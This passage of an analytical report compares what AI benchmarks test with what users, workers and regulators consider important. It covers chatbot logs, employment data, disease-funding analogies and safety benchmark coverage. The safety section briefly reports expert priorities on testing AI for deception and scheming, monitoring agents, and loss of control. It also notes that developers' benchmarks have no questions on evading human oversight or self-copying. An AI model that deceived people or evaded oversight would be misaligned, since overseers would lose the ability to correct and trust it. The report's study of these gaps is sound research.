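where z is the converted form of the correlation they hope to detect. For a correlation of 0.3, that comes to 85 categories. With 15, they would have only about a 19% chance of detecting it, and the correlation would have to be about 0.67 before the chance reached 80%. Hudson's 41 activities would be enough for a correlation of 0.43. Surveying more people makes each rating more precise, but it doesn't add categories.

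The problem is worse when many activities have no benchmarks. Eleven of the fifteen medical activities tie at zero, so the correlation depends almost entirely on where the other four rank. Even if those four had been the most wanted activities, in the right order, the correlation would have been only 0.78. With this many zeros, a more informative first test is whether wanted activities are more likely to have any benchmark at all. The four with benchmarks rank 1st, 11th, 14th and 15th by desirability, but four activities are too few to tell.

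The table also stops at the top 15, and a shortened list usually weakens a correlation. This is called range restriction. Height matters in basketball, for example, but it predicts much less about who plays best within a professional team, where everybody is tall. If u is the standard deviation of importance in the short list divided by its standard deviation in the full one, then a correlation of r in the full list becomes roughly

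r′ = r·u / √(1 − r² + r²·u²)

The desirability scores have a standard deviation of 0.44 across all 191 activities but only about 0.21 across these 15, so u is about 0.47. A correlation of 0.5 across all 191 would shrink to about 0.26 across the 15. Researchers can avoid this by using every activity they have ratings for, and Blagec and colleagues put their complete list online.

Errors in the ratings weaken correlations too. The reliability of a measure is the share of its variation that comes from real differences rather than error. If the importance ratings have reliability R₁ and the benchmark counts have reliability R₂, then

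observed correlation = true correlation × √(R₁·R₂)

If the true correlation is 0.5 and the reliabilities are 0.6 and 0.8, the observed correlation will average about 0.35, and a researcher will need 62 categories to detect it instead of 29.

The problem is probably much worse for the 15 medical activities. Their scores range only from 3.03 to 3.71, and Frühwirt and Duckworth's model gave each score an uncertainty of between 0.4 and 0.8. If these uncertainties are standard deviations and the errors are independent, the ratings within this list have a reliability of only about 0.16, so a true correlation of 0.5 would appear as about 0.2 even with perfect counts. This calculation is rough because the errors are probably related for similar activities, but the order of the 15 is clearly very uncertain.

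When reliability is this low, researchers need better ratings, because no correction can substitute for them. Reversing the formula and dividing the observed correlation by √(R₁·R₂) would turn −0.34 into −0.85, but it would also widen the interval by the same factor. The interval's lower end would then be far below −1, the lowest possible correlation.

The result also depends on how finely the taxonomy divides the work. Blagec and colleagues sorted their activities into broader types. The table has seven administrative activities with 3 benchmarks between them, seven clinical care activities with 14, and one scientific activity with none. Comparing these three types instead of the 15 activities lowers the total variation distance from 0.74 to 0.36. Clinical care now looks well covered, though 13 of its 14 benchmarks are for medical images and literature. Merging categories can lower the distance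 but never raise it. Splitting them can reveal gaps, but it also creates more zeros and leaves fewer ratings for each category. A researcher can report the result at two levels of detail, provided that both were fixed in advance.

### Health research and the burden of disease

Medical researchers have been making a similar comparison for much longer. In the 1990s, members of the US Congress and the public complained that the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest public funder of biomedical research, gave too little weight to how much harm each disease does. Researchers have since compared NIH spending with several measures of harm, including the disability-adjusted life-year (DALY), which combines years lost to early death with years lived in poor health.

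Gross, Anderson and Powe published an influential comparison of 29 conditions in 1999, using NIH funding from 1996. The number of people with a condition had no clear relation to its funding. Deaths had a weak relation, and DALYs accounted for 39% of the variation. Gillum, Gouveia and colleagues (2011), in *NIH Disease Funding Levels and Burden of Disease*, repeated the exercise for 2006 and got 33% for DALYs. They analysed the logarithms of funding and burden, so that a few very large values wouldn't dominate. The figures they published are also enough to calculate rank correlations:

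| Measure of burden | Variation in funding explained | Rank correlation with funding |
|---|---|---|
| DALYs | 33% | 0.59 |
| People with the condition | 6% | 0.46 |
| Deaths | 8% | 0.32 |
| New cases | none | 0.26 |

The choice of measure matters because diseases do harm in different ways. Depression ranked first of the 29 conditions in DALYs but near the bottom in deaths. Ear infections ranked second in new cases and next to last in DALYs.

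The method of calculation matters even more. If we correlate the same dollars with the same DALYs directly, without ranks or logarithms, the correlation is only 0.07. Much of the difference is due to AIDS, which received 24% of the money for the 29 conditions and caused 2% of the DALYs, a representation ratio of about 11, compared with 0.17 for depression. Without AIDS, the direct correlation rises to 0.28, while the rank correlation barely changes, from 0.59 to 0.61. So from the same figures, a critic of the NIH could accurately quote a correlation close to zero, and a defender could quote one around 0.6.

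Later studies seem to disagree partly for this reason. *The persistence of very low correlations between NIH research funding and disease burdens* (Carter and Gevorkian, 2024) compared each disease's share of funding directly with its share of the burden. When HIV/AIDS was left out, no measure of burden explained more than about 5% of the variation in 2019. *Allocation of National Institutes of Health Funding by Disease Category* (Ballreich, Gross and colleagues, 2021) found a simple correlation of 0.34 between DALYs and funding across 46 diseases in the same year. When it used logarithms, DALYs explained 29% of the variation, equivalent to a correlation of 0.54.

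Both approaches are valid. A direct correlation depends mostly on where the largest sums go. Ranks and logarithms give small diseases more influence, so they are better for testing whether a heavier burden generally goes with more funding. The same choice arises with benchmarks, because programming could dominate a direct correlation as AIDS does here. A researcher could report a rank correlation to describe the general pattern and total variation distance to show what share of the effort would have to move for the two distributions to match. For Gillum and colleagues' 29 conditions, the distance is 0.48, which is large given the rank correlation of 0.59.

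A single year's correlation doesn't show whether funders respond to need. Ballreich and colleagues found that NIH funding in 2008 explained 88% of the variation in funding in 2019. Changes in disease burden between those years were almost uncorrelated with changes in funding (0.08). The partial match between NIH spending and disease burden may therefore be due mainly to decisions the NIH made long ago.

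A closer match between research and need can be just as misleading, because the need may have changed rather than the research. In *Global distribution of research efforts, disease burden, and impact of US public funding withdrawal*, Schmallenbach, Bley and colleagues (2025) used a language model to link 8.6 million research papers to categories of disease, and checked the links against physicians' judgements. The gap between the world's research and its disease burden halved between 1999 and 2019. When they recalculated the gap with the mix of research held at its 1999 state, it narrowed almost as much. When they held the mix of diseases constant instead, the improvement disappeared. Researchers had hardly changed what they studied, but a decline in infectious diseases in some regions had brought the disease burden closer to the existing research.

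Benchmark studies will need the same check, because what people do with AI changes quickly. If people started using chatbots mainly for tasks that already had many benchmarks, research focus would seem to follow users even if nobody had built a new test.

These studies mostly treat equal shares as the ideal. *On the Unfairness of the ‘Fair-share Principle’ for Health Research* traces this assumption through several well-known studies, including the one by Gillum and colleagues, and criticises it. One difficulty is that a heavy burden doesn't guarantee that more research would help. Similarly, in a benchmark, a task whose outputs vary widely may need hundreds of items, while 20 might be enough for a simpler task that matters just as much. A ratio of 0.9 or 1.2 is therefore no cause for complaint, but a ratio of 0 is, because a benchmark can't measure a task it doesn't include.

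The NIH lists disease burden among the factors it considers, but its funding correlates with DALYs at only about 0.3 to 0.6 by most of these methods. Benchmark makers have no such policy, so their choice of tasks probably doesn't follow users' rankings much more closely. To have 80% power, a study needs 20 categories to detect a correlation of 0.6 and 85 to detect one of 0.3.

### Software research and "no correlation"

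Software engineers have rated research directly. For *How Practitioners Perceive the Relevance of Software Engineering Research*, Lo, Nagappan and Zimmermann (2015) wrote short summaries of 571 papers from leading conferences and invited 3,000 technical employees of Microsoft to judge them. Each person saw 40 random summaries and could rate the research as essential, worthwhile, unimportant or unwise, or say that they didn't understand it. The 512 participants gave 17,913 ratings, and 71% of the ratings from people who understood the research were "essential" or "worthwhile".

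Lo and colleagues then checked whether researchers were more likely to cite the papers that practitioners valued. They used only papers from the oldest conferences in their sample, held in 2009 and 2010, to allow time for citations to accumulate. The rank correlation between citations and the share of "essential" ratings was −0.07. It was −0.13 for "essential" and "worthwhile" ratings combined, and 0.04 for "unwise" ratings. None was statistically significant, and Lo and colleagues concluded that there was no correlation.

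That conclusion is too strong. A result that isn't significant means only that chance could easily have produced it. The published p-values imply that the comparison involved about 85 papers, so the 95% interval around −0.07 runs from about −0.28 to 0.15. A strong relationship in either direction is therefore unlikely, but a weak one is still possible.

The ratings were also noisy because each paper had only about 27 usable ratings on average. If 20% of a paper's raters called it essential, the share among all Microsoft engineers could plausibly be between 9% and 38%. This noise pulls the observed correlation towards zero, so the true relationship may be somewhat stronger.

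The same mistake appears in accounts of NIH funding. *Assessment of Prevention Research Measuring Leading Risk Factors and Causes of Mortality and Disability* reports that Gillum and colleagues found no association between funding and mortality. They actually estimated that twice as many deaths was associated with 12% more funding, with a 95% interval from 2% less to 27% more. A fairer summary is that funding probably had a weak positive association with mortality, though the data couldn't rule out no association.

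Lo and colleagues surveyed a single company and wanted others to repeat the survey more widely. *How do Practitioners Perceive the Relevance of Requirements Engineering Research?* (2020) later reported how 153 practitioners around the world rated research on requirements engineering, the branch of software engineering concerned with working out what a piece of software needs to do.

Every idea in Lo and colleagues' survey came from a published paper, so researchers had already chosen to study it. Practitioners could say that a paper was unimportant, but the ratings couldn't reveal a problem that they cared about and nobody had studied. A wider panel wouldn't fix this, and a survey that asks users to rate existing benchmarks would have the same limitation.

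## What do the comparisons show for capability benchmarks?

Researchers have compared AI benchmarks with chatbot requests, workers' wishes, employment and pay, and they keep finding large areas of work with few or no tests, while programming nearly always has many. But most of these studies measured people's priorities only indirectly, and the one large survey of workers compared their answers with research papers and start-ups instead of benchmarks.

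### What people ask chatbots to do

Within a year of ChatGPT's release, *The Shifted and The Overlooked* (Ouyang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) compared 94,145 samples of conversation with 2,911 datasets for language research. The conversations came from ShareGPT, a public collection to which people add their own chats through a browser extension. The datasets came from Hugging Face, a website where researchers share data and models. GPT-4 described the task in each conversation sample in its own words. This produced 13,783 labels, from email editing to dream analysis, which the researchers then merged into broader groups.

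More than two-thirds of the datasets were for answering questions or classifying text, but users mostly wanted the model to write something. Help with writing made up 21.3% of requests and coding 19.9%. Ouyang and colleagues also identified six kinds of request that researchers had largely overlooked, which together made up about 23% of the samples: advice, design, planning, discussion, analysis and evaluation.

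Some of this gap comes from the labels. "Question answering" describes a format and "advice" describes a purpose, so a dataset of people's questions about their careers could fit either. Ouyang and colleagues took the datasets' task types from their Hugging Face descriptions and the users' task types from GPT-4, which makes such mismatches likely. Many datasets on Hugging Face are also for training models rather than testing them. The study is now mainly of historical interest, because developers no longer judge chatbots by how well they classify text.

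Miller and Tang looked at the benchmarks that developers advertised in 2025. They took their six capabilities from a survey of Danish workers, using tasks that ChatGPT could plausibly do in half the usual time, and checked them against requests to Claude. They manually assigned about 20 benchmarks from seven developers' announcements to these capabilities. The last column gives the number of benchmarks they discuss under each capability.

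| Capability | Share of Claude use | Benchmarks discussed |
|---|---|---|
| Technical assistance | 65.1% | 7 |
| Reviewing work | 58.9% | 0 |
| Writing new material | 25.5% | 2 |
| Finding information | 16.6% | 8 |
| Summarising | 16.6% | 2 |
| Structuring data | 4.0% | 0 |

The rank correlation between the two columns is about 0.2, but six categories are far too few to support any conclusion. The zero for reviewing work is more informative, but it overstates the gap. The shares for technical assistance and reviewing work add up to 124%, so at least 24% of use must have counted as both. One of Miller and Tang's examples is correcting errors in existing software, which SWE-bench tests. Only reviewing things other than code had no standard test.

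By contrast, the table overstates coverage of ordinary fact-finding. The eight benchmarks counted under finding information include GSM8K, AIME and MATH-500, which consist of maths problems, and few people would describe solving those as looking something up.

Both studies depend on chat logs, which can hide specialised needs and omit tasks that people never bring to a chatbot. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) used a nationally representative survey of American workers and found that measures based on chat logs tend to put too many conversations into generic activities shared by many occupations. If such a measure classifies a lawyer's contract and a student's essay as "editing documents", a benchmark of student essays will seem to cover both.

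### What workers want to hand over

The WORKBank survey avoids this problem by asking workers directly. Between January and May 2025, Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025), in *Future of Work with AI Agents*, collected ratings from 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations. For O\*NET tasks that they did themselves, workers rated how much they would want an AI system to do the task for them if it could do it completely, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (entirely). Before answering, they considered whether they enjoyed the task and whether they feared losing their job. The average rating was above 3 for 46.1% of the 844 tasks.

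Shao and colleagues also had 52 AI experts rate how well current systems could do each task. They then used a small OpenAI model to match the tasks with companies backed by Y Combinator, a large investor in start-ups, and with research papers on AI agents.

Shao and colleagues describe the start-ups' choices as a critical mismatch, because 41.0% of the matches between companies and tasks involved tasks that workers had little wish to automate. But such tasks make up about 54% of the list if the dividing line is a rating of 3, so companies choosing tasks at random would have matched them even more often. Shao and colleagues also found no significant difference in the number of companies per task between tasks with high and low ratings for desire and capability. Start-ups seem to have paid little attention to workers' wishes rather than worked against them.

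Research papers were a better match because they were more concentrated on tasks that workers wanted to hand over and that AI could not yet do well. Even so, the three tasks with the most papers (1,109 to 1,169 each) all belonged to computing occupations. One of them was applying expertise "to create or apply new technology", which describes almost any paper about AI, so the count probably exaggerates how much research was about computing as an occupation.

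WORKBank's best-known correlation, 0.17, is between workers' wishes and experts' ratings of what AI could do, so it does not measure whether researchers follow those wishes.

Each task also received few ratings. The original 1,678 participants gave 7,016 ratings, or about eight for each of the 844 tasks, so the exact order of the tasks is uncertain. Workers can also give a task a low rating and still want AI's help with it. In 47 of the 104 occupations, workers most often wanted an equal partnership with AI. In the arts, design and media, only 17.1% of tasks had an average rating above 3, but one participant who wanted "no content creation" from AI still hoped it would make the workflow less tedious. A benchmark could test that kind of help even though it ranks low on the automation question.

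### Employment and pay

Wang and colleagues compared 43 benchmarks with the whole US labour market. In each benchmark, an agent acts in an interactive environment, such as a website, and at least some tasks resemble paid work. The benchmarks contain 72,342 tasks. The researchers used GPT-5 to match a sample of 10,288 to O\*NET's job families and work activities. They measured importance by the number of people in each occupation, and then by that number multiplied by the median salary.

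Computing and mathematical occupations make up 7.6% of US employment. *Toward agent benchmarks that reflect human work*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that they received 8,622 of the matches. Wang and colleagues give the total as 19,179, which is larger than the sample, presumably because one example can count towards several occupations. On these figures, computing and mathematical occupations received 45% of the matches, about six times their share of employment.

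Few benchmark examples matched other office work. Legal occupations got 0.3% of the matches and architecture and engineering got 0.7%, although Wang and colleagues estimate that about 70% of the work in each is digital. Management, with 1.4%, looks even more neglected when they measure importance by pay, because managers earn more than most workers. Personal care also had few examples, but its neglect looks less serious by that measure because the work pays badly.

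Wang and colleagues also found that benchmarks concentrated on two of O\*NET's 41 work activities, getting information and working with computers. They stress that these account for only 3.1% and 2.4% of employment when each job is weighted by how important the activity is to it. But 41 equally important activities would each account for 2.4%, so these two are about as important as a typical activity. The benchmarks are unbalanced because they had many examples of these two and very few of interacting with other people, which nearly every job involves.

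Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* (2026) counts occupations instead of examples. Mercor supplies human experts to AI developers and runs its own benchmarks, called APEX, so it stands to gain if developers decide they need more tests of professional work. Its map includes 29 public benchmarks for agents, all still hard enough to distinguish between models. An occupation counts as covered if at least one of its O\*NET tasks matches five or more benchmark prompts.

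By that rule, the benchmarks cover 208 of 923 occupations (23%) and 924 of 18,797 tasks (5%). These are some of the job families:

| Job family | Occupations covered | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Computing and mathematics | 29 of 36 | 81% |
| Legal | 5 of 7 | 71% |
| Business and finance | 33 of 48 | 69% |
| Management | 21 of 56 | 38% |
| Education and libraries | 9 of 62 | 15% |
| Healthcare practitioners | 12 of 89 | 13% |

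Legal work is well covered on Mercor's map, although it received almost none of the examples in Wang and colleagues' sample. The two studies used different benchmarks and also measured different things. Mercor's map counts lawyers as covered if they have five prompts, even if programmers have thousands. A covered occupation has only about four covered tasks on average, while O\*NET lists about 20 for a typical occupation. Readers can use the map to find work that has no tests, but not to judge whether the tested work has enough.

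### Tasks without the organisation around them

A benchmark can include the right task and still leave out what makes that task hard in a real job. *Harder Than the Task* (Barres, Barton and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone in human resources who has to establish employees' service dates after a merger. The calculation may be trivial, but the facts are scattered across a handbook, the merger agreement, an outside consultant, a benefits administrator and former employees. Some sources may conflict, some information may be confidential, and there is a deadline.

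Barres and colleagues used organisation theory to list six conditions that create such difficulty:

- The task depends on other people's work.
- Information is scattered, contradictory or hard to put into words.
- Someone else has the authority to decide.
- The timing or order of the work matters.
- People have conflicting interests, or the worker faces rewards and penalties.
- Circumstances change while the work is under way.

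They then collected 522 prominent benchmarks from public indices, award-winning or highlighted conference papers, and the reports of leading AI developers. Claude Opus 5.5 read the paper behind each benchmark, or a web page if there was no paper, and judged whether the benchmark included each condition.

Only 118 of the benchmarks (23%) included any of the six conditions, and about half of those included just one. Scattered or contradictory information was the most common condition, but only four benchmarks required the agent to get information from colleagues. Coverage is improving, from 1 of the 49 benchmarks from before 2023 to 42 of the 129 from 2026. The conditions are also more common outside the best-known benchmarks. Among 523 conference benchmarks that Barres and colleagues selected because they involved organisations or games, 77% included at least one.

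Two of the paper's four authors work at Mercor, which has an interest in finding gaps. The paper also doesn't measure what users want. Its argument that these conditions matter is based on theory and on research on social skills and management, though anyone who has needed a colleague's approval can easily believe it. The count is probably somewhat low, because a benchmark can include a condition that its paper doesn't mention. When the researchers repeated the coding for 40 benchmarks, the model gave the same answers 94% of the time, so it was consistent, but it may have repeated its mistakes.

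### Clinical evaluations

Early evaluations of language models in medicine rarely tested them on paperwork. Blagec and colleagues had found the same of older medical benchmarks. *A framework for human evaluation of large language models in healthcare* reviews studies in which people judged the models' answers. Clinical decision support made up 28.1% of the uses tested, medical education and exams 24.8%, patient education 19.6%, and answering medical questions 15.0%. All other uses, including administrative work, made up the remaining 12.5%. By contrast, doctors in the American Medical Association's survey most often named automating administrative burdens as AI's biggest opportunity.

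The review counts tested uses and the survey counts doctors, so their figures can't be compared directly, but administrative work falls at opposite ends of the two lists. The review also leaves out evaluations with no human judges, which probably included many more exam questions. *Analyzing evaluation methods for large language models in the medical field* includes both kinds. Of its 142 evaluations, 37.3% relied on test questions and 56.3% on the judgement of medical professionals. Exams were therefore common, but less dominant in medical research than critics sometimes suggest. Researchers tested GPT-3.5 most often, which dates these evaluations to before MedHELM and other benchmarks closer to clinical practice.

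### Whose priorities the studies measured

The main studies differ in what they counted and in what they compared it with.

| Study | Measure of research focus | Measure of importance | How they matched the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ouyang and colleagues | 2,911 language datasets | Requests that users chose to share | GPT-4 labels and dataset descriptions |
| Miller and Tang | About 20 advertised benchmarks | Requests to Claude | By hand |
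| Shao and colleagues | Start-ups and papers on agents | Workers' own ratings | GPT-4.1 mini |
| Wang and colleagues | Examples from 43 agent benchmarks | Employment and pay | GPT-5 |
| Mercor | 29 agent benchmarks | None (every occupation counts equally) | Prompts matched to O\*NET tasks |
| Barres and colleagues | 522 prominent benchmarks | None (conditions come from theory) | Claude Opus 5.5 |

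Only Shao and colleagues asked people what they wanted, but they didn't count benchmarks. Blagec and colleagues' small study of 15 clinical activities is still the closest to a direct comparison between users' ratings and the number of benchmarks.

The choice of stand-in matters most for programming, which gets far more attention than its share of employment warrants. The large number of coding benchmarks looks reasonable when judged by requests to Claude, where technical assistance is the most common use, but excessive when judged by requests to ChatGPT, where programming makes up less than 5% of consumer messages. These studies therefore can't establish that users in general would want fewer programming tests. Some people also argue that coding skill carries over to other work, which would be a separate reason for the emphasis.

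What people use AI for can also differ from what workers want automated. The ten occupations in WORKBank with the strongest average wish for automation accounted for only 1.26% of Claude use around the start of 2025. That share would be easier to interpret alongside the number of people in those occupations.

### Does physical work explain the gap?

Comparing chatbot benchmarks with all employment may be unfair, because chatbots can't do physical work such as repairing a roof. Wang and colleagues included physical jobs, and only two of their 43 benchmarks concern physical work. But they also estimated how much of each job is digital, so the objection can be tested.

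Let p be a job family's share of all employment, d the proportion of its work that is digital, and D the proportion of all work in the economy that is digital. Its share of digital work is then

p·d / D

Suppose that half of all American work is digital and that computing jobs are entirely digital. Computing's share of digital work would then be 7.6% ÷ 0.5, or 15.2%. That is twice its share of employment but about a third of its 45% share of matches. The 45% share would be proportionate only if about 17% of all work were digital.

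Leaving out physical work would make the shortage of management benchmarks look worse. About 88% of management work is digital, so if the figure for the whole economy is 50%, management's share of digital work is 1.76 times its share of employment. The shortages in law and engineering would also look worse, as long as less than about 70% of all work is digital. So physical work explains some of the apparent excess of programming tests but none of the shortage in these three fields.

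Twelve of Mercor's 22 job families, including all those in the table above, consist mostly of office and professional work. They contain 193 of the 208 covered occupations. Leaving out the other ten families, which include construction, farming and food preparation, raises coverage from 23% to 36% of occupations. Physical work therefore accounts for part of the missing coverage, but nearly two-thirds of the occupations in the remaining twelve families still have no covered task.

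### Does the gap depend on what researchers count?

The number of items is a poor measure of effort. Software can generate thousands of shopping requests in the time it takes a lawyer to write one realistic case. Three of the benchmarks Wang and colleagues studied (ColBench, WorkArena and WebShop) contain 68% of the 72,342 tasks, so a simple count of tasks would mostly describe those three.

The researchers' sampling method largely prevents this. They added examples from each benchmark in small batches until they found no new kinds of work, usually stopping at 300 examples or fewer. As a result, the three largest benchmarks supplied only 14% of the sample.

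The size of the programming surplus still depends heavily on whether one counts benchmarks, examples or matches. Wang and colleagues class 8 of the 43 benchmarks (19%) as software engineering. This is probably an undercount, because several of the science benchmarks, such as SciCode, also test programming. The eight software engineering benchmarks supplied 25% of the sampled examples, while computing as a whole received 45% of the matches. If half of all work were digital, a proportionate share would be 15.2%, so programming would get between slightly more than its share of digital work and three times that share. A careful critic of benchmarks should give that range, and not simply say that programming gets six times its share of employment.

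Changing the unit of counting does less to narrow the gap for management and law. Wang and colleagues have no benchmark group specific to either field, though their general office benchmarks include some management and legal work. Counting money or experts' hours might narrow the gap, because professional tasks are expensive to write. The Remote Labor Index, for example, contributed only nine examples, but each was a complete freelance project. None of these studies measured spending or hours, and none could count companies' private tests, so their findings describe only public benchmarks.

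### Can language models do the matching?

Language models, which make mistakes, did most of the matching in these studies. Ouyang and colleagues had three graduate students check 100 of GPT-4's labels. The students judged none of them incorrect, which suggests that fewer than about 3% of all its labels are plainly wrong. But the average score was 1.76 out of 2, so about a quarter of the labels they checked were only partly correct.

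Wang and colleagues checked 90 examples and found about 90% agreement. They also describe a check of 20 examples from each benchmark, with 92% to 93% agreement. In either case, the error rate is small compared with computing's 45% share of the matches but large compared with management's 1.4%. If a tenth of all the matches were wrong and all of those belonged to management, its share would rise to more than 11%. Errors are unlikely to be that one-sided, but the exact order of the rarely tested fields is unreliable.

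A more likely error is that the model matched too many tasks to computing, because agents do all of these tasks on a computer. The software-engineering benchmarks supplied only 2,572 of the sampled examples, yet computing received 8,622 matches. Some of the difference must come from programming in other benchmarks, and some may come from counting one example under several computing occupations. But Wang and colleagues mention a task, building a music recommendation system, that could belong to either media or computing. If the model usually matched such tasks to computing, the 45% is too high.

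The general pattern doesn't depend on using language models to do the matching, however. Miller and Tang did their matching by hand and found a similar gap outside technical work, as Blagec and colleagues did in medicine.

Comparisons based on O\*NET may miss some gaps, because they can't show that a task is untested if O\*NET doesn't list it. A Stanford working paper from October 2026 used interviews with workers to list what they do, and found 79 tasks missing from O\*NET in six occupations, according to EconoTimes' *Worker Interviews Add 79 Tasks Missing From O\*NET Database* (2026). That is about 13 per occupation, on top of the 20 or so that O\*NET lists for a typical one.

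### What survives the objections

The best-supported finding is a shortage of public tests for digital work outside programming. The shortage appears whether importance is measured by employment or by pay, and physical jobs don't account for it. Management is the clearest case, since Wang and colleagues' sample has few tests of it and Mercor's map omits most of its occupations. The evidence on law is mixed. Work that depends on colleagues is also rare in prominent benchmarks, although that result comes from a single language model's reading of the papers. Newer benchmarks such as GDPval and JobBench, which start from people's jobs, have begun to fill some of these gaps.

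There is much weaker evidence that benchmark makers ignore what users rank as important, because hardly anyone has tested it. The data for a better test largely exist. WORKBank has workers' ratings of 844 O\*NET tasks, and Wang and colleagues have matched benchmarks to O\*NET. A study with that many tasks would have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation as small as 0.1, whereas with the 15 clinical activities the correlation would have to be about 0.67. Having few ratings per task and many tasks with no benchmark would weaken the study somewhat, but it would still be far more informative than any comparison so far.

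## What do the comparisons show for safety benchmarks?

The benchmarks that AI developers report most often barely test some of the risks that specialists and regulators consider most important, such as AI helping with cyberattacks and humans losing control of AI. Public tests for these risks exist, so the gap is partly due to what developers choose to report. Some benchmarks labeled as safety tests also measure mostly general ability, which makes safety testing look more extensive than it is.

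### Why risks are harder to rank than tasks

The importance of a risk depends on how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. For a chatbot, the expected harm from one type of request is roughly

expected harm = p · f · h

where p is the share of all requests that are of this type, f is the share of those that the model answers unsafely, and h is the average harm from an unsafe answer. Most safety benchmarks measure only f.

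*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and showed how much the other terms can matter. In one example, Claude 3 Haiku, an old Anthropic model, refused 97.8% of a benchmark's requests about self-harm and 95.1% of its hateful or toxic ones. In a public collection of real chatbot conversations, about 5 requests in 10,000 concerned self-harm and 14 in 10,000 were hateful or toxic. If every answer other than a refusal is unsafe, a million requests like these would produce about 11 unsafe answers on self-harm and 69 on hate. Hate is then the bigger problem unless an unsafe answer on self-harm does more than about six times as much harm as one on hate, which many people would think likely.

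Few benchmarks help with this judgement. Yu and colleagues found that 79% of the 210 benchmarks scored safety mainly or entirely as pass/fail. Only 36 distinguished between more and less serious harms, and only 14 of those included a principled reason for their scale.

Two models with the same benchmark score can pose very different risks to the public, because the number of people exposed also matters. To illustrate their advice, the same researchers built a small benchmark of conversations with American teenagers about mental health. In scenarios about suicide attempts, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 each fell short of a good answer 12.5% of the time. But the researchers estimated that the potential harm from OpenAI's model was about 14 times as large, mostly because far more teenagers use ChatGPT. The estimate relies on rough assumptions about who uses which chatbot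 and how often.

The people harmed by a chatbot may not be its users. For example, a fraudster may ask a chatbot to write a phishing email that costs someone else their savings. In a usage log, that request looks like any other request for help with writing. Asking users what they care about can therefore work well for capability benchmarks but miss much of what matters for safety.

### What the public, specialists and regulators put first

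Jakesch and colleagues asked 516 members of the American public, from a sample matched to the US census, and 140 AI practitioners to choose the five most important of 12 values for AI. *Are We Aligned?* (Yamani, Baslyman and Ahmed, 2025) reused the results. Both groups' top five included privacy, safety, transparency and accountability. The remaining value was fairness for practitioners and performance for the public. When asked about particular uses of AI, such as medicine and banking, both groups rated privacy highest. Safety came next for the public, while fairness and human autonomy came next for practitioners.

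The two groups therefore agreed on most of the list. But the items on it are values, which are much vaguer than risks. One person who chooses "safety" may be thinking of a wrong diagnosis and another of a biological weapon.

Yamani and colleagues also gave the same choice to language models. The choices of the eight most consistent models had rank correlations of 0.69 to 0.88 with practitioners' choices and 0.37 to 0.53 with the public's. Benchmark makers now often use language models to write items or to decide which risk an item covers. If they also let a model judge what is important, its answers may be closer to developers' views than to the public's.

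Technical specialists answered a different question. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, invited 515 researchers to rate areas of research on AI reliability and security, and 53 did so. There were 105 areas, and respondents rated only those they knew. They scored importance from 1 to 5 by how far they agreed that solving an area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic damage. They also rated how much progress $10 million could buy in two years. These five areas had the highest combined scores:

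| Research area | Importance | Raters |
|---|---|---|
| How abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 | 3 |
| Testing for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 | 4 |
| Testing for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 | 3 |
| Overseeing and monitoring AI agents | 4.67 | 9 |
| Testing for cyberattack skills | 4.50 | 4 |

The order could easily change because so few people rated each area. If one more specialist had given the first area a 3, its importance would have dropped to 4.50, the same as the last area's. The specialists also rated eight other areas as highly important but too hard to advance with that money, including control of access to models and research into how models work internally.

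The survey's design partly explains why its results differ from the public's list. O'Brien and colleagues left out research on AI's social effects, so respondents couldn't rank job losses or loneliness. Their threshold for severe harm also favours disasters over small harms to many people, unless those harms add up to billions of dollars. And they recruited mainly people whose papers they had used as examples of each area, so many respondents were probably rating their own field.

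The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI singles out four systemic risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) attacks, large-scale cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. It doesn't rank them, but each resembles one of the specialists' top five. Privacy, which the public and practitioners rated highly, isn't among the four.

### What the benchmarks in developers' reports test

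In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) compared benchmark questions with the European code. They began with the benchmarks that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google mentioned in public documents, and removed those that test only coding or mathematics. They kept five and added Humanity's Last Exam, which gave 194,955 questions in total. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, then matched each question against the 13 capabilities and nine behavioural tendencies that the code links to systemic risk. A question could match more than one. On a sample of 597 questions, the model's agreement with human experts, corrected for chance, was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for tendencies.

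| Capability or tendency | Questions |
|---|---|
| Hallucinating (stating false things as fact) | 104,640 |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 |
| Unreliable performance | 36,258 |
| Manipulating, persuading or deceiving people | 642 |
| Cyberattack skills | 31 |
| Knowledge about CBRN threats | 17 |
| Acting autonomously | 5 |
| Evading human oversight | 0 |
| Copying or improving itself | 0 |
| Doing AI research | 0 |

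A safety assessment based only on these six benchmarks would suffer from construct under-representation. But the numbers are low partly because of which benchmarks Prandi and colleagues chose. Four of the six are general tests of knowledge and reasoning, and the commonsense questions in one of them aren't designed to test whether a model can evade oversight. The researchers' list of benchmarks in developers' reports includes tests from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, that both OpenAI and Anthropic used, but these are not among the six. The study also leaves out confidential evaluations by outside organisations.

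Public tests of these risks do exist. In *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) assembled 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks and sorted them under the code's four risks, though they say coverage is uneven. The shortage that Prandi and colleagues found is therefore mainly in the general benchmarks that developers were reporting by 2025, rather than across all the tests researchers had built.

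Their most reassuring figure is misleading. They calculated that 88.2% of the questions relate to harmful manipulation, compared with 1.7% for CBRN risks, 0.8% for cyberattacks and 0.4% for loss of control. But the code doesn't specify which capabilities and tendencies belong to which risk, so they had to decide, and they counted every question about hallucination or bias as a question about manipulation. Most of the hallucination questions are ordinary exam questions from MMLU, which they included because a wrong answer is a false statement, but getting a chemistry question wrong isn't manipulation. If only the 642 questions about manipulation, persuasion and deception count, the share is 0.3%, lower than for any of the other three risks as the researchers measured them.

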